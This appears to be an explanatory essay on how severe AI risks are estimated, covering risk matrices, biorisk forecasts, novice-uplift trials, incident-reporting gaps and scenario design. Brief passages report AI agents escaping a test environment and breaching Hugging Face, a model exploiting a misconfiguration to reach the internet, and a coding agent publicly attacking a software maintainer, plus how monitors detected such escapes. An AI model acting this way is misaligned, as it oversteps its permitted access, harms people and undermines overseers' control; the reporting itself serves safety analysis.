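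Combining many experts' forecasts is another option. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports five surveys of American experts between March and May 2020. The pooled estimates of US COVID-19 deaths that year ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, well short of the 337,000 reported by the end of December, but the pooled 90% range included that figure every time. Those ranges were very wide, with upper ends between 517,000 and 1.7 million. Hospitals would have had too little capacity if they had planned for the middle of the pooled forecast, and more than they needed if they had planned for the top.

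A range also can't cover possibilities that never occurred to anyone. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and divided 100 failures among them. One group's diagram left out the starter, the ignition and mischief. This group should have raised the share for "all other problems" from 8% to 47% to account for the missing causes, but they only doubled it. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did hardly any better. Leaving out causes makes a disaster look less likely, while leaving out consequences, such as an infection spreading beyond the people first exposed, makes it look less severe.

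### Averages of severity levels hide the worst outcome

Many organisations avoid numerical estimates and rate severity on a scale, often from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of experts' ratings of AI risks, shows how to average such ratings. In its example, a risk has a 20% chance of causing negligible harm (level 1), 30% minor (2), 30% substantial (3), 15% severe (4) and 5% catastrophic (5). The average is 2.55, about halfway between minor and substantial.

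That average treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. Suppose instead that each level is ten times as bad as the one below it.

| Level | Chance | Units of harm | Chance × harm | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | under 0.1% |
| 2 Minor | 30% | 10 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 3 Substantial | 30% | 100 | 30 | 4% |
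| 4 Severe | 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 22% |
| 5 Catastrophic | 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 73% |

The expected harm is 683 units, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the top level. On the same scale, the average score of 2.55 corresponds to about 35 units, which understates the expected harm by a factor of 19. Ranking by average score would also place this risk below one that is certain to cause substantial harm, which scores 3 but has an expected harm of only 100 units.

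The result depends on the assumption that each level is ten times as bad as the last. If each level is only three times as bad, the catastrophic level accounts for 34% of the expected harm. MIT FutureTech also plots the combined chance of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm, which is 50% here. This combined chance preserves information that is lost in the average, although it gives a catastrophe no more weight than a substantial harm.

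Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the numbers on an ordinal scale only show order, so adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning. He adds that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so a catastrophic risk may end up at level 4 before anyone calculates an average. He suggests that it can make sense to add an even more extreme level, so that raters who avoid the top still choose the right one.

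A risk matrix is a grid that combines a hazard's severity and likelihood ratings into a priority such as low, medium or high. In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%, and can give the same rating to risks of very different size. If the severe hazards are rare and the mild ones common, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* reports that assessments of terrorism often have this pattern.

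Risk matrices can distort likelihood as well as severity, and they can overstate the more severe event as well as understate it. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one of an ounce five times an hour and the other of 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the larger leak gets the higher priority because it is more severe. But the small leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. The error comes from the likelihood scale, whose top category covers both weekly and hourly events.

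### A high rating can be costly to the rater

These scales leave room for judgement, and the people applying them often prefer a particular result. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, engineers score a hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, and the total determines how strictly they must develop the product. Krisper says that moving a borderline hazard from the strictest class to the one below can halve the development effort. Engineers may define exposure by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts, and the choice could change the score entirely. An engineer could choose the definition that requires less work without writing anything false.

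Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that teams building AI systems often have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a higher risk rating may delay deployment or oblige the company to spend more on controls. They also warn of "normalized deviance", the gradual acceptance of lower safety standards, in which a team notes a concern, goes ahead anyway, and finds it easier to do so the next time.

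Murphy and Matthews base this claim on earlier research into organisations and did not measure how AI teams rate risks. It is still plausible, and it fits what the banker told Haldane about severe stress tests. In 1986, engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls NASA's treatment of them disdainful. Their case suggests that a warning can fail even when specialists are willing to give it. But a few notorious cases can't show how often this happens, because people rarely write about warnings that managers heeded or that turned out to be wrong.

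This kind of pressure can lower the severity rating, the likelihood rating or both, depending on which is easier to dispute. Severity is probably easier to dispute when the worst outcome has never happened, because no one can cite a past case to show that a mild scenario is too mild.

Murphy and Matthews would replace broad ratings with 64 checkable factors, such as how many people a system affects and how hard its mistakes are to fix. This gives raters less freedom to choose a convenient answer. But their method adds the scores together, so many reassuring answers could still hide one catastrophic possibility.

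Ord and colleagues warn that people building a model tend to reach the answer they want, so a project's advocates tend to find it safe and protesters tend to find it dangerous. They recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate it, and that the two teams repeatedly criticize each other's work.

### When people overestimate the danger

People overestimate many risks, particularly vivid ones. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, how often 41 causes of death occurred. Respondents overestimated rare causes, including tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, but diseases actually killed about 15 times as many. Their errors closely followed newspaper coverage, although the researchers note that the newspapers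 might have reflected public opinion instead of shaping it.

Discussing a remote danger can make it seem more likely. In the 1970s, biologists said publicly that organisms with recombinant DNA might escape and cause harm. The scarier the speculation, the more publicity it got, and according to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A frightening scenario written for an AI stress test could have the same effect on its readers.

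The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a related mistake probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. Suppose a regulator can remove either a one-in-10-million chance of 10,000 deaths or a one-in-1,000 chance of 50 deaths. The second risk has 50 times the expected deaths, but a regulator who thinks only of the worst case will remove the first. That regulator may have estimated the severity accurately but ignored the likelihood.

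A similar worry applies to the argument from flawed analyses. If a small chance of an enormous harm always justifies action, anyone can demand action by describing a large enough harm, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people assign to an AI disaster are far from tiny, but that answers the objection only if there are good grounds for those probabilities. Ord and colleagues reply more generally that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, it's just as likely that not dropping it will, so the two possibilities cancel out. On this view, a critic who claims that a disaster is possible despite a safety argument should be able to describe how it would happen.

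Experts sometimes overestimate severity too. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which found that only 37% of predictions were between 50% and 150% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case forecasts were still higher than the actual toll. A health agency that raised those four forecasts because it assumed experts always guess too low would have made them less accurate.

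The case for heavy tails needs the same caution. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns against trusting such laws more than the data justify, and against relying on quantities calculated from them without checking those quantities directly. Newman stresses that a Pareto curve is only one way to fit lopsided data. The sizes of American wildfires span six orders of magnitude but may follow a curve that falls off sharply for the largest fires.

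In the accident example, an exponent of 1.1 means that half the expected harm comes from losses more than 1,000 times the minimum. With an exponent of 1.5, that threshold falls to four times the minimum, and one accident in eight exceeds it. Even if losses follow a Pareto curve, an estimate of 1.1 from 100 accidents has a standard error of about 0.11. An analyst therefore can't confidently rule out an exponent of 1.3, which would put the threshold at ten times the minimum, or one below 1, which would make the expected loss infinite.

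Because no such record exists for AI, a developer who argues that a harm has a heavy tail has to show how it could keep growing once it started. Harm can keep growing from an infection that passes from person to person or malicious software that copies itself between computers. The most harm a poison can do is much smaller if it affects only the people who swallow it, however frightening it is.

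## Has the severity of AI risk been underestimated?

Showing that someone underestimated a harm requires comparing their estimate with the harm that followed. This isn't possible for the gravest harms from AI, because they have not happened. Researchers have instead studied parts of the problem, such as whether reporting rules would capture a serious incident, whether experts foresaw how fast models would improve, and whether a model that does well on a biology test can help a beginner in a laboratory. The results are mixed, and much of the evidence people cite about severity is really about likelihood.

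### Incidents that reporting rules can miss

California and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. If the laws don't cover a kind of harm, it will also be missing from the record people later use to judge how bad AI incidents get.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps. It proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on older rules in fields such as public health and finance. It then applies them to ten incidents to see whether they would have flagged each one, at which step and on what evidence.

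| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (countries need to coordinate) | State-backed hackers using an AI coding tool for espionage; sexualized deepfakes made by thousands of users of the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (share information or offer support) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
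| Discard (no international response) | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

The criteria worked well for incidents that began at a definite moment, were severe on their own and clearly had AI among their causes. Harm that builds up gradually was harder to assess. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would be severe enough to escalate, and the case escalated only because one criterion lets assessors group incidents that share a cause. Grok's users made up to 6,700 deepfakes an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but together they would score 4 or 5.

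Gomez and colleagues trace these difficulties to three layers: data, definitions and triggers. The data layer concerns who can detect what. Definitions depend on the data and determine what counts as an incident, which harms matter and how to score them. Triggers, the thresholds that oblige someone to act, depend on both. In the chatbot case, the company holds the conversations but sees little of what happens to users afterwards, and the usual severity scales have no description that fits emotional dependence. As a result, nobody can tell when an incident has crossed the threshold, however well lawmakers draft it.

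The researchers found four design habits that produce such blind spots. One is waiting for proof of harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. But a developer that detects a theft may never learn what the thieves did with the weights. By contrast, World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately.

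Another habit is to assess incidents one at a time. SB 53 has no provision for adding them up, and its thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Twenty incidents that seemed unconnected and killed 40 people each would kill 800 without crossing the threshold. The EU's AI Act instead has a threshold that is too vague to apply. It covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but developers have no practical way to spot such breaches in their data.

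The last habit is to treat every harm as an event. Psychological harm across millions of users has no start or finish, so a rule written for events applies either always or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud all the time and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count.

This is good evidence that the rules have blind spots, but it doesn't show how much harm they miss. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the proportion that escalated can't be generalized. They applied their own criteria to the incidents, and other assessors might reach different results. The paper's points about Californian and European law come mainly from reading the texts. In the paper, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of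 harm, but both escalated on severity once the assessors had grouped the incidents, so how serious these cases look seems to depend a good deal on how assessors combine them.

Two of the incidents involve AI agents, systems that take actions without a person directing each step, and both show how a low first rating can mislead. Security researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens from an exposed database at the agent platform Moltbook. The actual harm rated 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues put the potential harm at 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. Counting only actual harm would make this a minor incident. In the other incident, a coding agent researched the background of a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, then publicly attacked him. The agent's operator and underlying model remain unidentified, so there is no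 developer's estimate to compare with what happened.

The criteria can also exclude a severe outcome entirely. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because AI could have detected the danger but did not cause it. This boundary is defensible, but it means that a company's failure to act on a warning is left out of a record of AI incidents.

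### Experts expected capable models later than they arrived

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for 2028. They were also asked how each of 13 possible AI capabilities would change their forecasts. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the laboratory troubleshooting test.

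Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about a development they considered among the most dangerous.

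But the experts misjudged how soon the likelihood might rise. The question fixed the severity at more than 100,000 deaths, so their answers can't show whether they would have underestimated the death toll.

It isn't clear that the likelihood rose fivefold, even according to forecasters. After o3's result was known, the institute surveyed a second group of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that this group's median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two groups had different members, so nobody necessarily changed their mind. Still, a test result that was expected to multiply the risk by five had no visible effect on the median. Members of the second group also disagreed widely, with the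 middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Williams and colleagues also asked the experts how much precautions would help. The median forecast rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25% when the experts imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these precautions to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is encouraging, but they were assuming that the precautions existed. A developer that cited the 0.4% figure as evidence of low residual risk would be assuming what a stress test is supposed to check.

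### Forecasters expected too much of beginners

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) argued that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Within months, models were outscoring specialists on biology tests. This made the argument look out of date, but the tests don't measure what a person can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI tools blocked, while the other could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, both groups worked without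 guidance on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result is far from what the forecasters had predicted, though a difference of one person is no evidence that AI makes people worse at biology.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
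|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They overestimated what beginners could do even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the basics are. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

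The trial is therefore a real example of people overestimating a danger because of impressive test scores. A developer that had multiplied its risk estimate when o3 beat the virologists would have set it too high, at least for beginners in mid-2025. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concludes that the risk then was lower than most experts had inferred from the tests alone.

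### How far the laboratory result goes

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to matter.

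Partial progress suggests that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. On one task, growing human cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Someone with eight months instead of eight weeks might have used that kind of advantage to make a finished product. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

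The models were also from mid-2025, and how long the result will hold depends on why they failed to help. Improving the written advice won't change much if beginners fail because they lack hands-on skill, but a better model could help if they fail because the advice is wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. It also found that newer models gave more accurate advice. That doesn't prove that beginners would succeed with the newer models, but it makes the original result less reassuring. Hong and colleagues themselves say that their result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

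Beginners also get less out of a model than it is capable of. On the VCT, leading virologists scored 22% on average, beginners with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an on-screen study of this kind and concludes that models can bring people with little training to expert level or above. A trained biologist who knows which answers to distrust might gain much more than a beginner, both at the bench and on a screen, but the trial did not measure this.

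A newer and larger study also found that expert-sounding advice doesn't always help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports Amazon's test of an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. The participants planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only an internet search. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. In biology, 19% of the plans written with the model showed expert-quality instruction, nearly twice the level at which Amazon's criteria flag a concern. Yet the model did not materially improve the biological plans. It materially improved only the radiological plans, and in that field Amazon added protections and retested the model until it no longer met the criteria.

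Amazon counted a gain as a material improvement only if it was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, statistically significant, and present both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. A smaller gain would count as no material improvement. The study also compares averages, whereas the severity of an attack may depend on the few most capable people in the group. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists' scores are estimates of what would have happened.

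### What 272 experts believe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries about 24 risks, from privacy breaches to weapons. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. In two further rounds, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

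The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from 24 AI risks in two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new precautions specific to AI. In the other, companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

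| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures show that many experts take catastrophe seriously and don't expect ordinary precautions to remove the danger. They also show which risks worry experts most. They are much weaker as measurements of the danger, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than verified frequencies.

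The numbers are high partly because "catastrophic" is defined broadly. A risk qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. MIT FutureTech, which published the scale, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a very expensive fraud wave with no deaths could get the same rating as a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates for the period to 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35% in an earlier forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths.

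Reporting means instead of medians can also raise the estimates. If five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, their median is 0.3% but their mean is 4.3%, almost all of it from one person. The epidemic forecasts above are medians, while the survey reports means. The survey's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks works out at about 4.6% a year, some 15 times the 0.3% that the median forecaster gave for a large human-caused outbreak. The two questions cover different events, but part of the gap may come from the choice of average.

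Saeri and colleagues also warn against treating the 18 risks as independent, because the risks overlap and the same chain of events could set off several of them. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The team also points out that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

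The survey can't support the claim that AI companies underestimate severity. The experts judged the danger from all AI systems over five years, while a developer usually judges one model with its own safeguards in place. The experts could be right that the total danger is large even if the developer is right that its model adds little. Showing that the developer's estimate was too low would require that estimate, an independent one for the same model and the same harm, and some way to tell which was more accurate.

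### Too low, too high and unchecked

Forecasters have expected models to match experts on difficult tests later than they did, by years in the one case that the Forecasting Research Institute could check. Severity ratings of incidents have probably been too low where the harm was spread thinly over many people or where luck prevented it, although nobody has measured by how much. Only the second error is about severity itself, and it concerns harms that are already happening.

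Estimates of how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory have been too high, at least for the models of mid-2025. Estimates of how well beginners would do without AI were also too high. No trial of this kind has covered trained biologists or current models, so extending the finding to them would be rash.

No one has checked how many victims the largest harms would have. Even the best forecasting studies don't include estimates of this number. They give the probability of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, which could mean just over 100,000 deaths or 50 million. If the sizes of such epidemics followed the Pareto curve described earlier, the average one would kill 300,000 people with an exponent of 1.5 and 1.1 million with an exponent of 1.1. The same 0.3% forecast would then mean either 900 or 3,300 expected deaths a year, and no survey or trial so far can show which is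 closer. Forecasts of what safeguards would achieve are also untested, and the experts' probabilities of catastrophe can't be compared with events until 2030.

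## How severe should the scenarios be, and how are they built?

Nobody has measured how many people the largest AI harms would hurt, so testers have to choose how bad a scenario to test against. They can pick a severe but plausible event, look for the worst case, or run a reverse stress test, which starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to what could cause it. The same safeguards may look strong or weak depending on which standard testers choose.

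### Plausible, worst or reversed

A severe but plausible scenario is much worse than normal conditions but still believable to the people who must prepare for it. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, mentions two such scenarios. An industry taskforce wrote them for British financial firms, and both involve attackers using new AI technologies. This standard is attractive mainly because managers are more likely to spend money on a threat they believe in.

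But people judge plausibility by what they have already seen. If asked for a plausible scenario, Japanese scientists before Fukushima and biosecurity experts before o3's virology result would probably have described one that was too mild.

Looking for the worst case removes the need to judge how likely it is, which helps when a technology has little history. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a training card for British defence projects, lists possible worst cases such as corrupted data, a lost internet connection and a misidentified target. It also points out that a strategic decision based on false advice from a trusted system could matter more than any single action by an autonomous weapon.

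The card gives no rule for when a scenario is severe enough, and it's hard to see what such a rule would be based on. Someone testing the biology assistant could switch off its input filter, then its output filter, then assume a perfect jailbreak and a government that does nothing. Any set of safeguards would fail under those conditions, so good and bad sets would get the same result. Testers can set limits in advance, such as two broken safeguards and a month before anyone notices, but they still have to decide which limits are plausible.

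A reverse stress test doesn't require people to agree beforehand on how likely any event is. It shows how much would have to go wrong to cause a failure, much like the "cliff-edge" points in the European nuclear tests. But testers find only the routes to failure they can imagine and may overlook major ones, as the mechanics did with the incomplete diagram of car faults.

### Building a scenario

A useful scenario has enough detail for one person to run it and another to dispute it. For the biology assistant, it would state the starting event (such as a jailbreak appearing on a forum), who uses the jailbreak, and which safeguards are working at the time. It would also state how long the developer takes to notice and then to respond, how far the harm spreads, and how long it lasts. It would give the harm in units such as deaths or dollars, because two people can agree that an attack would have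 "serious consequences for public health" while one imagines 20 deaths and the other 20,000.

The safeguards in place depend partly on the stage a model has reached. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments for models under research, close monitoring of models that the company's staff use, and protections against misuse after release. If a scenario begins while a model is still in training, testers shouldn't assume that the post-release protections will help.

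Delays can matter more than anything else in the scenario. Suppose ten people catch an infection, each infected person passes it to two others five days later, and 1% of those infected die.

| Days until the spread stops | People infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,270 | 13 |
| 45 | 10,230 | 102 |
| 60 | 81,910 | 819 |
| 65 | 163,830 | 1,638 |

The attacker and the pathogen are the same in every row. Doubling the delay from 30 to 60 days multiplies deaths by more than 60, so the severity of the result depends largely on how quick a response the tester assumes.

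OpenAI has published detection times based on real incidents. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new monitoring in place, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Once someone orders a stop, OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the same announcement.

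A tester should treat these figures as optimistic. They come from OpenAI itself, which expanded its monitoring after the July incident and so knew what that kind of escape looked like. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour in response to new monitoring. And the figures leave out the time between reading an alert and ordering a stop, which might be the longest delay. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A manager who expects a stop to be that disruptive may want to be very sure before ordering one.

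### From a scenario to an estimate

Even a detailed scenario doesn't show how much to worry about it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as the combination of scenario building, which maps the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives each path a likelihood and an amount of harm.

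Most published estimates for AI cover only what a model can do, which Touzet and colleagues treat as just an input to a risk model. Published scenarios are also incomplete, because they tend to cover one field, such as cyberattacks, and often don't follow the chain of events through to the harm.

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely various sequences of failures are to damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns the method into a workbook for AI systems. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they consider what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed the same. For the biology assistant, they might suppose that it could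 place orders with laboratories but had no more knowledge than it has now.

The assessors work forward from capabilities, which can reveal harms that weren't on anyone's list, and back from harms, which can reveal routes that no capability test covered. Wisakanto and colleagues also want assessors to consider harm from an AI's incompetence as well as its competence. The assistant might help an attacker because it knows a lot of biology, but it might also cause an accident by giving a legitimate laboratory bad safety advice. A test of refusals would miss the accident because nobody made a dangerous request.

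Assessors then place each outcome in one of six severity bands. The bands cover several kinds of harm, including financial losses, job losses and environmental damage, but deaths are the easiest to compare.

| Band | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 to 20 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 to 700 | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 to 40,000 | The 9/11 attacks |
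| 4 Devastating | 40,000 to 3.5 million | The Iraq War |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million to 500 million | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | Over 500 million | A third world war |

The upper limits come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results: 21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues made each band wider than the one before because AI harms can cascade through society. This makes the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" much harder to overlook than on a scale from 1 to 5. In the infection example, changing the delay from 30 to 60 days moves the outcome from band 1 to band 3. But the bands are so wide that epidemics killing 50,000 and 3 million people both fall in band 4.

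To estimate likelihood, assessors split the scenario into steps. In a simple version,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 90%, 1% and 2%, the chance is about 1 in 5,600. If the last two values should each have been three times as high, it is about 1 in 600. The likelihood bands are mostly a factor of ten wide, so these two results fall in neighbouring bands. Splitting the problem still involves guesswork, but it lets a critic see which guess to challenge.

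The workbook combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, which brings back some of the problems with risk matrices. A severe harm with a greater than one-in-ten chance gets level 7, and so does a global catastrophe with a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The severe harm could amount to as few as 70 expected deaths, while the catastrophe amounts to at least 5,000.

To guard against underestimates, the workbook reports the highest risk level instead of an average, so mild scenarios can't offset a catastrophic one. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, it uses the highest estimate. But adding scenarios or assessors can raise the result and never lower it, so a thorough team may make a system look more dangerous than a hurried team would. In 2025 the workbook was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues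 left it to future studies to test whether different teams reach similar results.

Safety testing doesn't have to rely on estimates alone. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five also use deterministic tests, which require a system to survive a specified event however unlikely it is. Touzet and colleagues want such tests for AI too, but doubt that developers can yet give firm guarantees, because developers train models instead of designing each part and so can't predict a model's behaviour from its design.

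### What companies count as severe

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which dangers they track and what they will do about them. OpenAI has also said roughly how much harm it has in mind. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) focused on "catastrophic risk". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed the term to "severe harm" and was more specific about how many people would be harmed.

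| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' "severe" band | At least 700 killed | At least $7 billion |

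A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would fall far short of OpenAI's definition, but it would be severe on the workbook's scale and well over California's threshold. OpenAI now has to deal with both its own threshold and California's lower one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the definition may change.

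Other companies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition, which lets a company decide afterwards that a bad result wasn't severe. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

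OpenAI filters dangers by more than size. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions that a danger must meet: it has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. This excludes harms that nobody knows how to measure, as well as harms that build up slowly and could in principle be reversed, however many people they affect. It also excludes any danger that seems implausible today, until somebody changes their mind about it. Severe but plausible scenarios have the same weakness.

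A definition of severe harm can exclude political manipulation. In 2023, OpenAI's highest danger level for persuasion covered models that could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

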